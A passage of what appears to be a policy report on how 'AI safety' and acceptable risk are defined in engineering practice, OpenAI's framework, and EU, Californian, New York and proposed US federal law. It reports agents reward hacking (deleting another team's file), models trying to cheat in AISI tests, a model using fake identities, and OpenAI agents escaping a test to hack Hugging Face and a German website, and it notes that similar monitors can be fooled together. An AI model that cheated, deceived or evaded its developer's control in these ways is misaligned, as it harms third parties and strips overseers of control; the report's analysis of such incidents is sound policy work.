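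In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's existing safeguards, which include sandboxes and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass one review before employees use it outside the research environment and another before public release. Teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the sandboxes. A central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and output from the most capable research models also stops if that system becomes unavailable. OpenAI did not claim that a breach was impossible. It had paused work on its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October after a configuration error gave one of them limited internet access.

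A reviewer can check these measures. The 35-second figure, for instance, supports a claim about how quickly staff can stop a model, but it doesn't show how much damage the model could do in that time or whether anybody would order the shutdown.

Outsiders can't check most of this by testing a finished model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving independent evaluators employee-level access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and having them publish detailed reports at least every three months. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Such evaluators could check whether a monitor is switched on, which a test of the model alone would not show.

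### As far as reasonably practicable

British law can require safety without first settling the exact size of a risk. Since 1974 employers have had to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The meaning of that phrase comes largely from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer may leave out a safeguard only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In court, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

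The British test of gross disproportion is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. If a safeguard costs £3 million and prevents harm worth £2 million, an economist might recommend leaving it out, but a British employer may well have to install it. If the safeguard cost £200 million, the employer could probably refuse. The law doesn't set the point between those two costs at which the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

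The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds numerical guidelines. It treats a yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in normal circumstances. It regards a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, an employer has to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

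The rule suits AI in one respect, because people can often agree that a safeguard is worth having even when they disagree about the total risk. For example, OpenAI could hardly have argued that switching on its monitoring of the models' reasoning for the July 2026 test would have cost too much.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows how much a safeguard would help. In that case British inspectors usually go by established good practice, but there is little of it for frontier models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that AI's rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. The rule also doesn't justify every system that has all the practicable safeguards. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the British approach is to stop the activity, and judging whether it is intolerable requires an estimate of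 the risk.

### Limits for aircraft, reactors and AI

Aviation and nuclear power have numerical targets that are much lower than anything a developer could show by testing an AI model.

| Setting | Limit or target | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Large airliners | One in a billion per flight hour | A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft |
| US nuclear reactors | One in 10,000 per reactor per year | Serious damage to the reactor core |
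| A major industrial site in Britain | One in 5,000 per year | An accident that kills 50 people or more |
| OpenAI's framework | No stated probability for accepting a risk | An incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test the airliner target by flying one aircraft, so engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if all three fail in the same hour, the probability of losing it in any given hour is one in a billion. For software, aviation authorities require more rigorous development and checking when a failure would be more serious, rather than a calculated probability of failure.

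The multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently. An AI developer might use three monitors that each miss one attack in 1,000. If the monitors are similar models, an attack that fools one may well fool the others. Even if only 1% of the attacks that fool the first monitor also fool the other two, about one attack in 100,000 will get past all three. That is 10,000 times the rate for independent monitors, which would be one in a billion.

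The nuclear figures also show how easily small probabilities are misstated. Khlaaf and Myers West quote two levels that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr recommended for a person's yearly risk of death from nuclear power: an upper limit of one in 10,000 and a much lower design target. The quotation gives the target both as one in 100 million and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is one in ten million. Few readers would notice this tenfold mistake, because nobody has any experience of the difference between such small risks.

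The British limit for industrial sites is a useful comparison for OpenAI's framework because both concern accidents that kill about 50 people. HSE states how often such an accident may be expected. OpenAI considers "the scale and probability of harm" and adds safety margins, but its rules for accepting a risk set no threshold for an acceptably low probability. In practice it relies on tiers of dangerous capability, such as whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. A good reason for using these tiers is that they are easier to test than a probability of disaster. But they show only what a model could do, not how likely somebody is to use it that way.

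If an AI framework adopted HSE's figure, a developer trying to show from the operating record alone that a system met it would need, by the rule of three, about 15,000 years without such an accident. The developer would therefore have to rely mostly on arguments about the model's abilities and safeguards, and the resulting risk estimate might be little more than a guess.

### Comparing models that all sometimes cheat

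Comparisons are often possible without an exact figure for total risk. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with results for 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often agents reward hack, or cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

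Of the 20 models in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A company that chose GPT-6.2 Astra over Gemini 3.8 Flash could reduce cheating by a factor of nearly 80 if its tasks were like Gray Swan's. This is good evidence for the relative sense of safety, in which one system can be much safer than another in a particular respect although neither is absolutely safe.

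A cheating rate of 0.8% isn't necessarily low enough. An agent that cheated at this rate on a million tasks would do so 8,000 times. There are also only 25 scenarios. Even if a model had behaved perfectly in all of them, and they were a random sample of real tasks, it could still cheat in up to about 12% of other scenarios, by the rule of three. Spoiling a spreadsheet and breaking into another company's servers also count equally toward the percentage. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026), AISI has warned that the harm could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

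An older worry is that safety scores may not measure safety at all. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general ability, and compared it with the models' results on safety tests. Several popular safety tests, including some on truthfulness and ethics, followed general ability closely. A developer could therefore improve its results on these tests just by training a more capable model. But more capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help people make weapons.

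A safety score that rises with ability can still reflect a real improvement in safety. For example, a medical assistant that knows more may give fewer dangerous answers. But the score can't show that the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable, or that the improvement extends to dangers that grow with ability.

The models in that study are long out of date, but later results support the concern. The models in AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests were more capable, yet every one tried to cheat, and some did so after recognising that the rules forbade it. Testers have also changed their methods. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and it measures agents' actions as well as their answers.

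### Estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand

There may be no agreed probability of catastrophe to compare with a limit. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has long dismissed the danger of extinction as negligible. Dario Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without drastic action. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. If informed people can't agree whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in ten, the phrase "acceptable risk" might seem meaningless.

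People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Their figures cover different outcomes and periods, and only some are based on the assumption that governments will act. A developer who releases one model adds only part of the total risk. But even people who answered the same question in the survey gave widely different answers, so more careful wording would not remove the disagreement.

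People who disagree about the total risk can still agree that a certain safeguard would halve it. Such comparisons are enough for choosing between two safeguards or two models, but not for deciding whether to build either model, because the safer one may still be far too dangerous. A comparison also needs a sensible baseline. Some people propose accepting an AI system if it fails no more often than an average human. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this for safety-critical systems because AI fails in different and less predictable ways.

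Another approach is to look for an upper bound on the risk that both sides accept. This can work for a weak model, since even a pessimist may agree that a program that plays noughts and crosses can't cause a catastrophe. The bound is likely to be high for stronger models. Suppose a government will accept a risk of one in 10,000, and one expert estimates the risk at zero and another at 10%. If the government averages the estimates, weighted by how likely each expert is to be right, it can go ahead only if it gives the pessimist no more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being right, and few governments could justify that much confidence. The weakness of this argument is that it gives a lot of influence to anyone who offers a high estimate, when no forecaster has a track record on human extinction by which to judge them.

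A precautionary rule would put the burden of proof on developers when the harm could be enormous and irreversible. Westover suggests, for example, that developers should have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research. Nobody would have to calculate a probability each time. But Westover recognises that precautions also carry risks, since a long pause could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary build powerful AI first.

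How much precaution is worthwhile also depends on the disputed estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a year's delay would postpone medical advances and so cause a million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 has to reject the delay, because even removing the whole risk would not be enough. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the delay if it removes more than one part in 800 of that risk.

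The remaining reply is that people who disagree about the number can still agree on a fair way to choose a limit. Legislatures do this for speed limits and air pollution. They can hear from experts who disagree, publish their reasons and change the limit as evidence arrives. A fair procedure works well for disagreements over values, such as how much danger to accept for faster medical progress. It can't settle a disagreement over facts, because a fair vote that a model is safe doesn't make the model less likely to kill people. It may also be too slow if developers release new models every few months.

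None of these replies provides an agreed number for catastrophic risk. Comparison and the British rule can still justify many safeguards without one, so the lack of a number isn't a reason to do nothing. But it is a much bigger problem for a developer who wants to claim that the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

### Who may accept a risk for other people

People may choose to take risks that nobody may impose on them. A climber may choose a dangerous route, but a factory may not expose its neighbours to the same danger just because its managers think the product is worth it. In a 1969 paper, Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Later researchers questioned the figure, but few doubted that consent matters.

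Under its framework, OpenAI decides whether the residual risk of its own models is acceptable, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and sometimes from outside experts. It records its justification and what might make that justification invalid. The company knows its models better than anyone else, which makes it a good source of evidence about the risk. But it gains from going ahead, while most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in the decision. Lowrance's distinction between measuring risk and judging safety applies here, because expertise in measuring a risk doesn't give anyone the right to accept it for others.

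Outside evaluators have less to gain, but they have no mandate from the public either. They can report that a safeguard works or that a safety case is flawed. As part of a government, AISI has a somewhat better claim to speak for the public, but it says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

An elected government has a stronger claim to accept risks for its citizens, as it does whenever it licenses a medicine or sets a speed limit. Citizens can object, vote the government out, and sometimes get compensation, and they usually share in the benefits. These conditions make it easier to justify imposing a risk on people who voted against it, though not a risk that falls mainly on a minority who get nothing in return.

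For a catastrophe that could kill everyone, most of these conditions fail. Nobody would be left to receive compensation or to vote. The United States, where several leading developers are based, has about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfectly democratic American decision would leave the other 96% without a vote. Children and future generations would have no vote in any country.

Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't work, because one person could block any new technology. That person could also block a pause, since people might die waiting for a cure. Whatever happens, somebody will accept risks on behalf of others. An agreement between governments, including those of countries without frontier developers, would have a better claim to do this than one government would, and one elected government would have a better claim than a company. How much better depends on whether the people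 who bear the risk can see the evidence and change the decision.

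## What AI laws and public bodies regulate under the name of safety

A statute on AI safety has to define which harms count, how large they must be, which companies have duties, and who decides that the remaining risk is low enough. Lawmakers have made very different choices. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American texts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination among the harms that safe systems should avoid. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and enormous financial damage, so a model could satisfy either text without satisfying the other.

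Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for different groups to work together without agreeing on what it means. That looseness may help politicians pass a bill, but a company still needs to know whether the bill applies to it, which usually depends on a few words in the definitions.

### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly sorts AI systems by their use rather than their capability, as Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet note in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026). It bans a few uses and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a lift or a medical device. It is also high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists, such as screening job applicants.

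A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. This is close to the older engineering sense of safety. An explanatory note in the Act excludes parts meant solely for cybersecurity, so a fire alarm in a data centre can be a safety component but a program that only blocks hackers can't. The duties for high-risk systems go further, covering risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". The Act therefore treats discrimination as a rights problem, separate from safety.

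Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the system's risks and reduce them throughout its life. The provider must ensure that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". Like the ISO/IEC definition, this phrase doesn't specify who judges. The provider usually does, because for most uses on the list it also certifies its own compliance. A regulator can disagree later, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

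The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities are among the most advanced and could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

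A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation of people. The developer writes its own criteria for accepting each risk, usually as tiers of capability with a safety margin. It must justify these criteria to the EU's AI Office, and it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

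So the developer still makes the first judgement, as it does under a purely voluntary framework, but a public body sees the reasoning and can propose changes or a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it, though both still have to comply with the Act.

### Fifty people in a single incident

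California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

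The words "single incident" exclude harm that is spread across many incidents, however predictable the total. Suppose a chatbot has 200 million users and contributes to the death of one in a million of them each year. It contributes to 200 deaths a year, four times the threshold, but none is a catastrophe under SB 53 because each is a separate incident. A cyberattack on a hospital that seriously injured 51 people would count as a catastrophe.

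Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Booth's summary, that only a threat to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property counts, is a little too simple. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
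- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer's loss of control over a model therefore counts if it injures even one person, and deception can count before anyone is hurt. But an escape that harms only computers is hard to fit into the list, so OpenAI had no clear duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face break-in, even though the agents had carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control.

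SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The developer chooses the thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and nobody has to approve its models. The state can penalise a developer up to $1 million per violation for not following its framework, but it can't penalise weak commitments as long as the framework covers the required topics.

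New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court could then have decided that a model was too dangerous to release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law follows SB 53. The amendments lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 but removed the prohibition.

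New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law built around frameworks and incident reports.

The threshold has spread quickly. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the company's draft federal law would also apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is at stake. There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, since other laws already deal with most smaller harms, and a regulator that receives a report for every bad answer will miss the important reports.

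The case is much weaker for reporting than for halting a model, because small incidents are often the best warning of large ones. OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website in May 2026 and used it as a message board, but this did not become public until September. Company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it, according to a Reuters report that Irwin quotes in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026). An earlier report might have prompted someone outside the company to ask what else the agents were doing.

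### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests a model and what it has to pass.

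The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July and, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that this draft, unlike the state laws, did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) did require a single incident, and it used the familiar figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It also excluded risks from lawful federal government activity, so a lawful military operation could kill hundreds of people with a model's help without counting as a catastrophe.

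The July text is unusual in defining what makes a risk acceptable. Developers would have to mitigate a model's catastrophic risk enough "to ensure that the anticipated benefits" outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. Government-licensed private organisations would assess whether the largest developers' safeguards meet this standard, and could lose their licences if models they had verified were later found not to meet it.

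This definition could allow very large risks. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, which is an expected 1,000 deaths. American transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so this risk has a cost of $13 billion. If the model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion, the risk is acceptable under this definition. By comparison, the British limit of one in 5,000 a year is for an industrial accident that kills just 50 people.

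The definition also wouldn't require a $1 million safeguard that halved the danger, because the benefits outweigh the risk without it. Under the British rule, an employer who left out such a cheap safeguard would almost certainly be breaking the law.

The same arithmetic sets a very strict standard for extinction risk. At $13 million per life, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of about $1,000 trillion, around nine times the world's yearly output. Hardly any model could have benefits that large, so whether a powerful model passes would depend almost entirely on whose estimate of extinction risk the assessor believed. Experts' estimates differ enormously.

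The rules on who is covered have gaps too. In the July text, a developer must publish a framework only if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A laboratory that spent $5 billion building a superintelligence but sold nothing would be exempt. SB 53 has a similar gap because its coverage also depends on revenue.

The July text defines a "frontier" model as one whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure. The official in charge could raise this threshold but not lower it, so if better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the official couldn't bring it under the law.

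In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a revised FRONTIER Act without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the July bill with her. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), the revised bill made the federal rules a minimum for the states and added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. They describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

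Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, who couldn't release the model while the evidence was in dispute. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer can release a model once it is satisfied with its own safeguards.

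The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, is a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties.

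The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. CAISI could require the company to maintain meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research. These powers make sense only if safety depends partly on whether people have time to understand one model before the next arrives, which no test of a single model can show.

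The table compares the laws and proposals. For the FRONTIER Act, it follows the July text except where it mentions the revision.

| Law or proposal | Harm threshold | What it regulates | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, with no minimum | Systems, by their use | Usually the provider | Reduce the risk until what remains is acceptable |
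| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: systemic risk | Significant effects across the EU, with no fixed number | The most capable general-purpose models | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | Assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Developers of frontier models | The developer | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents within 15 days |
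| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | The developer | Much the same, but report within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | The same figures; the revision adds self-improving AI | Developers, by computing power, revenue and spending | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | Publish a framework, follow it, hire an auditor and report incidents |
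| MONITOR Act | None needed for the approval rule, which applies before any harm | Advanced models, on release | A federal regulator, using independent tests | Get approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government standards; "serious and immediate danger" for emergency orders | Frontier models, including internal use, and the pace of development | The Commerce Department | Meet the standards, admit evaluators and pay for some harm to others |

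### A hiring tool that marks down women

Of these texts, only the EU AI Act clearly covers a biased hiring tool. Screening applicants is on its high-risk list, so the provider has to check the data for bias and reduce the risk of discrimination to an acceptable level. The employer has to assign a competent person to oversee the tool, with the authority to overrule it. But an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed these duties until December 2027. When the European Commission proposed the amendment, Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said it would "let loose unsafe AI systems" (quoted in Parra-Orlandoni et al.). Her use of "unsafe" includes threats to fundamental rights.

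The American frontier laws don't cover the biased hiring tool, because rejecting a job applicant causes no physical injury and isn't one of the model behaviours the laws list. Very few hiring tools would reach the laws' training threshold of 10^26 calculations. Even a company that built one on a frontier model wouldn't have to report the bias as a safety incident.

Other American laws do apply. Suppose again that the tool shortlists 20% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women, so that the women's rate is three quarters of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below four fifths of the men's is evidence of discrimination, so the employer might have to show that the tool's criteria are necessary for the job. New York City has also required yearly bias audits of many hiring tools since 2023. If a safety law leaves out bias, other laws still cover it,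 but applicants depend on how well officials enforce them.

### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

The EU AI Act prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. A chatbot that pushed a lonely teenager towards self-harm might fall under this ban, though the company would probably argue that the chatbot had failed to help a vulnerable user rather than exploited one. Under the Code of Practice, even one death that a general-purpose model helped to cause is a serious incident, which the developer has to report within ten days.

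Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, even a hundred such deaths would not count as a catastrophe, because each would be a separate incident. Encouraging suicide in a conversation also isn't obviously one of the behaviours the laws list. Legislators had reasons for dealing with this danger elsewhere, though it would be odd to tell the parents that a law on AI "safety" has nothing to do with their child's death. Companies can reduce the risk of suicide with age checks and crisis lines, but these would not stop an AI from helping to build a weapon.

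California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has required operators since January 2026 to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The Great American AI Act would have left state laws of this kind in place, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. In Congress, Sen. Schiff also addressed chatbots in a separate bill, on children's use of them, published months before the MONITOR Act (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). It would require companies to offer crisis resources, notify parents promptly if a child is at risk of imminent harm, and pay for annual independent child safety audits. Both of Schiff's bills concern safety, but they protect different people from different dangers, and neither needs a definition of safety that covers both.

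### A model that evades its developer's control

This case appears by name in nearly every text, yet they would have treated the Hugging Face incident differently.

The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control among its four risks, so a developer has to look for it before an incident occurs. *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that Article 55 of the AI Act covers risks from development as well as use. But another article excludes testing from the Act if it happens before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Lawyers could dispute which provision applies, particularly if one of the models was not yet on sale.

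SB 53 lists evading control as a way to cause a catastrophe, but requires a report of lost control only if somebody dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act's July text dropped that condition, so OpenAI would very probably have had to report the break-in under that version. But the July text doesn't define "loss of control". The term might include an agent that ignores an instruction to stop and is shut down a second later, which could produce thousands of reports.

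The MONITOR Act's approval rule applies when a company wants to release a model, so by itself it would not have stopped an internal test. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might have stopped it, since they would examine models before internal use. They could also have noticed that monitoring was switched off, if they had examined the test as well as the model. Hugging Face could have claimed compensation under the draft's liability rule, because it was a third party and OpenAI had not intended the attack.

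The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. In 2026, less than two months passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face. California may act sooner, since it announced its own proposals in November, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

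### New names for the safety institutes

While legislators were adding "safety" to statutes, governments were removing it from the names of the bodies that test AI. In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount. He said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. The summit series had begun at Bletchley Park as the AI Safety Summit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that these meetings have shifted from safety to investment, adoption and national sovereignty.

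Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of bias, since the institute had earlier listed biased outputs among the matters relevant to safety.

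For the most capable models, Kyle was largely right. A few months later the institute launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment, which has little to do with crime. In 2026 it tested whether models cheat, and published a report in which, as Irwin recounts, an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities". A model that deceives people without any criminal telling it to is a safety problem by almost any definition, and the institute still studies this problem under the name of security. When the institute changed its name, it also narrowed the range of harms it covers and added a team on criminal misuse.

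The American institute changed its name in June 2025, which Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported as "AISI becomes CAISI". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The renamed centre would help companies innovate, test AI systems for risks to national security, and oppose foreign rules that burden American firms. That last task was new, and it fits poorly with the others because a body that defends companies against regulation may be slower to publish bad news about them.

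The substance had already changed. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the government had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the aims it set for the institute's research partners, and added reducing "ideological bias". In September CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. Comparing a rival country's products with American ones suits the new mission, but a safety institute could have run the same test.

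In December 2025 the international network of these institutes also changed its name, replacing "AI Safety Institutes" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The new name describes its members' joint work, which is mostly developing methods of testing, and avoids the word "safety", which two of the most important members had already dropped.

Since then, American policy has moved back towards safety without restoring the word. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a bill would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. Hashim and Irwin report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that the White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force, whose first task was a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. In December it gave frontier developers until the end of the month to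 hire outside safety auditors.

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. By then the administration was deciding which models companies could release, although its vice president had dismissed worries about safety. The institutes' names are therefore a poor guide to how seriously a government takes dangerous models, though a better one to its view of bias. Both institutes stopped treating bias, at least in the sense of unfairness to women or minorities, as part of their work.

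### "Safe" as a promise to customers

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to children. Hashim and Irwin report that the attorneys general used consumer-protection law, following the model of New Mexico's case against Meta, rather than a law about frontier AI. Consumer-protection laws commonly ban companies from misleading their customers, so a state can sue a company that falsely calls its product safe.

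In a deception case, the court decides what the company led customers to believe and whether that was true. It doesn't have to decide how much risk society should accept. No minimum number of deaths applies, so a company can still be sued over a chatbot whose harms fall outside SB 53 because they happen one at a time.

The meaning of "safe" then depends on how an ordinary customer would understand it. ISO/IEC warn that this may be much closer to absolute safety than engineers intend. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot responds dangerously to one in 1,000 teenagers who mention suicide. The company might consider this an excellent result, but a parent who had read that the product was safe for teenagers could reasonably feel deceived, particularly if the company had not disclosed the figure. The company could answer that nobody expects perfection from a chatbot, or that "safe" is too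 vague to be a factual claim, but that defence would be awkward for a developer that also cites safety as a reason to trust it.

SB 53 similarly prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that claimed to monitor all its agents but left the monitoring off could break this rule even if nothing went wrong.

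Rules about claims are limited because a company can comply by claiming less. It could stop calling its chatbot safe, warn that the chatbot may encourage self-harm, and change nothing else. Consumer law can sometimes reach further, because many states also ban "unfair" practices. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A warning might not help the company much under this test, since a child in a crisis is unlikely to act on it. But the court would have to weigh the harm against the benefits, and so decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

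## What the phrase should mean in policy

A company that has to obey a law containing the word "safe" needs to know what lawmakers meant by it. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, lists the requirements for legal definitions in American and European law. A definition should include the cases that need regulating and leave out the rest. A person without expert knowledge should be able to apply it easily, and it should remain usable as the technology advances. In the United States, a statute can be invalid if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that each part of a definition should refer to something that officials can observe or find in documents.

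Schuett was writing about the term "AI", and found that existing definitions do badly. Some require a system to achieve its goals, for instance, which would exclude a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians. Schuett advises lawmakers to name the specific risks they want to reduce instead. "Safe" needs similar treatment, and four questions help to compare the proposals for defining it:

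- Can a court apply the definition?
- Does it cover the harms that led lawmakers to pass the law?
- Can a developer satisfy it on paper while the risk stays high?
- Does it make clear who decides?

The questions about courts and harms follow from Schuett's list. The other two questions matter because frontier developers now mostly judge their own safeguards, and *The Conscience Fallacy* warns that a developer can follow its framework exactly while the system remains unsafe.

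### Keeping the word broad

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety held by Columbia University and others, defines safety broadly as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes. Each sector would set its own thresholds for acceptable risk. The best argument for a broad meaning is that officials can respond to a new kind of harm without first proving that it counts as a safety issue.

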